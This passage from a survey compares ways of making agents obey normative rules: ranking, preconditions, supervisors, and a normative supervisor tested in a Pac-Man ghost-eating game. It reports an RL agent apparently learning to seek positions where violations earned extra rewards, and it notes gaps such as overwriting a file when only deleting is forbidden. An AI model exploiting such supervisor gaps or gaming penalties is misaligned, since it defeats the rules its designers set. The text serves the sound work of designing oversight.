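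The module also records each violation, which a designer can use to revise the rules. In one early test, for example, a vegetarian player ate a blue ghost without committing a violation that the supervisor could detect. Both had moved into a power pellet's cell at the same time, and the ghost became scared only after the player had committed to the move. The designers added a rule against entering a power pellet's cell when a ghost is near, and the next 100 games had no violations.

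Neufeld and colleagues also tried rules that take effect after a breach. One set of rules permitted the player to eat any ghost after the first violation. In 1,000 games there were 55 violations, and the player ate 97 ghosts. A stricter version permitted only further ghosts of the same colour, and there were 57 violations and 68 ghosts eaten. Neufeld and colleagues describe these violation rates as significantly higher than under the plain vegan rule and suggest that the agent had learned from the extra rewards to get into such positions. This mechanism is plausible, but the evidence is weak, since the difference between 43 ghosts eaten under the plain rule and 55 violations could easily be chance. Another set of rules included a contrary-to-duty obligation, which their logic can express directly.

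Later work changes the training itself. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, uses the supervisor during training, aiming to decide more systematically which actions to punish and how much. Neufeld (2024), in *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, adds a technique called violation counting. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, train agents to minimise penalties for violations, and report that this handles contrary-to-duty obligations, exceptions and obligations over time in their case studies.

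Penalties order the agent's options instead of removing some of them, which brings this line of research closer to ranking. When Neufeld and colleagues introduced the filter, they objected that training with rewards and penalties does not guarantee the desired behavior, and that objection applies here too.

### The methods compared

| Method | Can the agent break a rule at a cost? | What happens after a breach? | Who supplies the model? | What is guaranteed? |
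|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | Yes. The cost is the action's rank. | The rules still rank the remaining options. | The designer writes the rules and the effects of actions. | An optimal planner finds the plan with the lowest total, however high that is. |
| Preconditions | No. | The theory treats the history as impossible. | The designer writes the effects of actions and builds each prohibition into a precondition. | No plan contains a forbidden action. |
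| Maximally permissive supervisor | No. | No acceptable course remains, unless the specification provides for the breach. | The designer writes the effects of actions, the agent's program, the specification and a list of uncontrollable actions. | Every completed course complies, but there may be none. |
| Normative supervisor | Only when no action complies. | The supervisor checks the next action as usual, and some rules may apply only after a breach. | The designer writes the rules and the translation. The agent learns its policy by playing. | The agent complies whenever the supervisor finds a compliant action, but it may walk into a trap. |

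The normative supervisor is the most informative case in the dispute over whether to rank options or remove them. Its designers built it to remove options, but they still needed a way to rank options in positions where it removed all of them. Any agent that must act in every situation will need such a ranking, though an agent that can safely do nothing may not.

The methods can also work together, because the sorted sets of rules behind the ranking give a supervisor a series of weaker and weaker specifications. The supervisor could first enforce M(R0), which forbids moving the vase, at every step. If the robot had no way to get the book, the supervisor could fall back on M(R1), which allows gentle moves. For murder, the designer could leave out the fallback, so that the agent would give up its goal rather than kill. This combination would limit how bad any single step can be, but not the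 number of bad steps.

### What a language-model agent would need

A language-model agent chooses what to do by generating text, such as a command for a computer to run. Claßen and Delgrande designed their method for planners and did not apply it to language-model agents. Doing so would first require three things.

*Named actions.* A rule can apply only to an action that has a term in the theory. This requirement is easy to meet if the agent acts through a fixed list of tools, since each call has a name and arguments, like the term delete(file). It is much harder to meet if the agent can write and run any program. Forbidding deletion would not cover overwriting the file with an empty one, just as forbidding the robot to touch the vase did not cover moving it.

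Checking a single action may not require a *model of effects*, since the effects of murder played no part in Smith's ranking. Rules about the previous action need only a record of it. But to apply a rule that tests the state of the world, such as "do not delete a file that has no backup", an agent needs either axioms for how actions create and remove backups or a reliable way to check whether one exists. Planning ahead also requires a model of effects.

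The agent's behavior has to be reliably matched with the right action term. Banihashemi and colleagues provide the most relevant theory, which links a detailed description of an agent to an abstract one. Each abstract action corresponds to a ConGolog program over detailed actions. Delivering a shipment, for instance, consists of unloading it and then getting a signature. They identify conditions under which every sequence of detailed actions corresponds to exactly one sequence of abstract actions, so that an observer can follow the agent and describe its behavior in abstract terms. In the related paper *Hierarchical agent supervision*, Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lesperance study supervisors that use an abstract model of the agent's behavior.

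These results assume that the detailed level is also a basic action theory with a known set of actions. That is reasonable for deliveries, and perhaps for an agent with twenty tools, but not for one that can run arbitrary code. Errors in the translation would also carry over into the ranks. If a system labelled a rough move of the vase as gentle, the move would have rank 1 instead of 2, and if it labelled the move as dusting, the rank would be 0. The ghost that became scared too late is a small example of such an error, in a game with five actions and hand-written rules.
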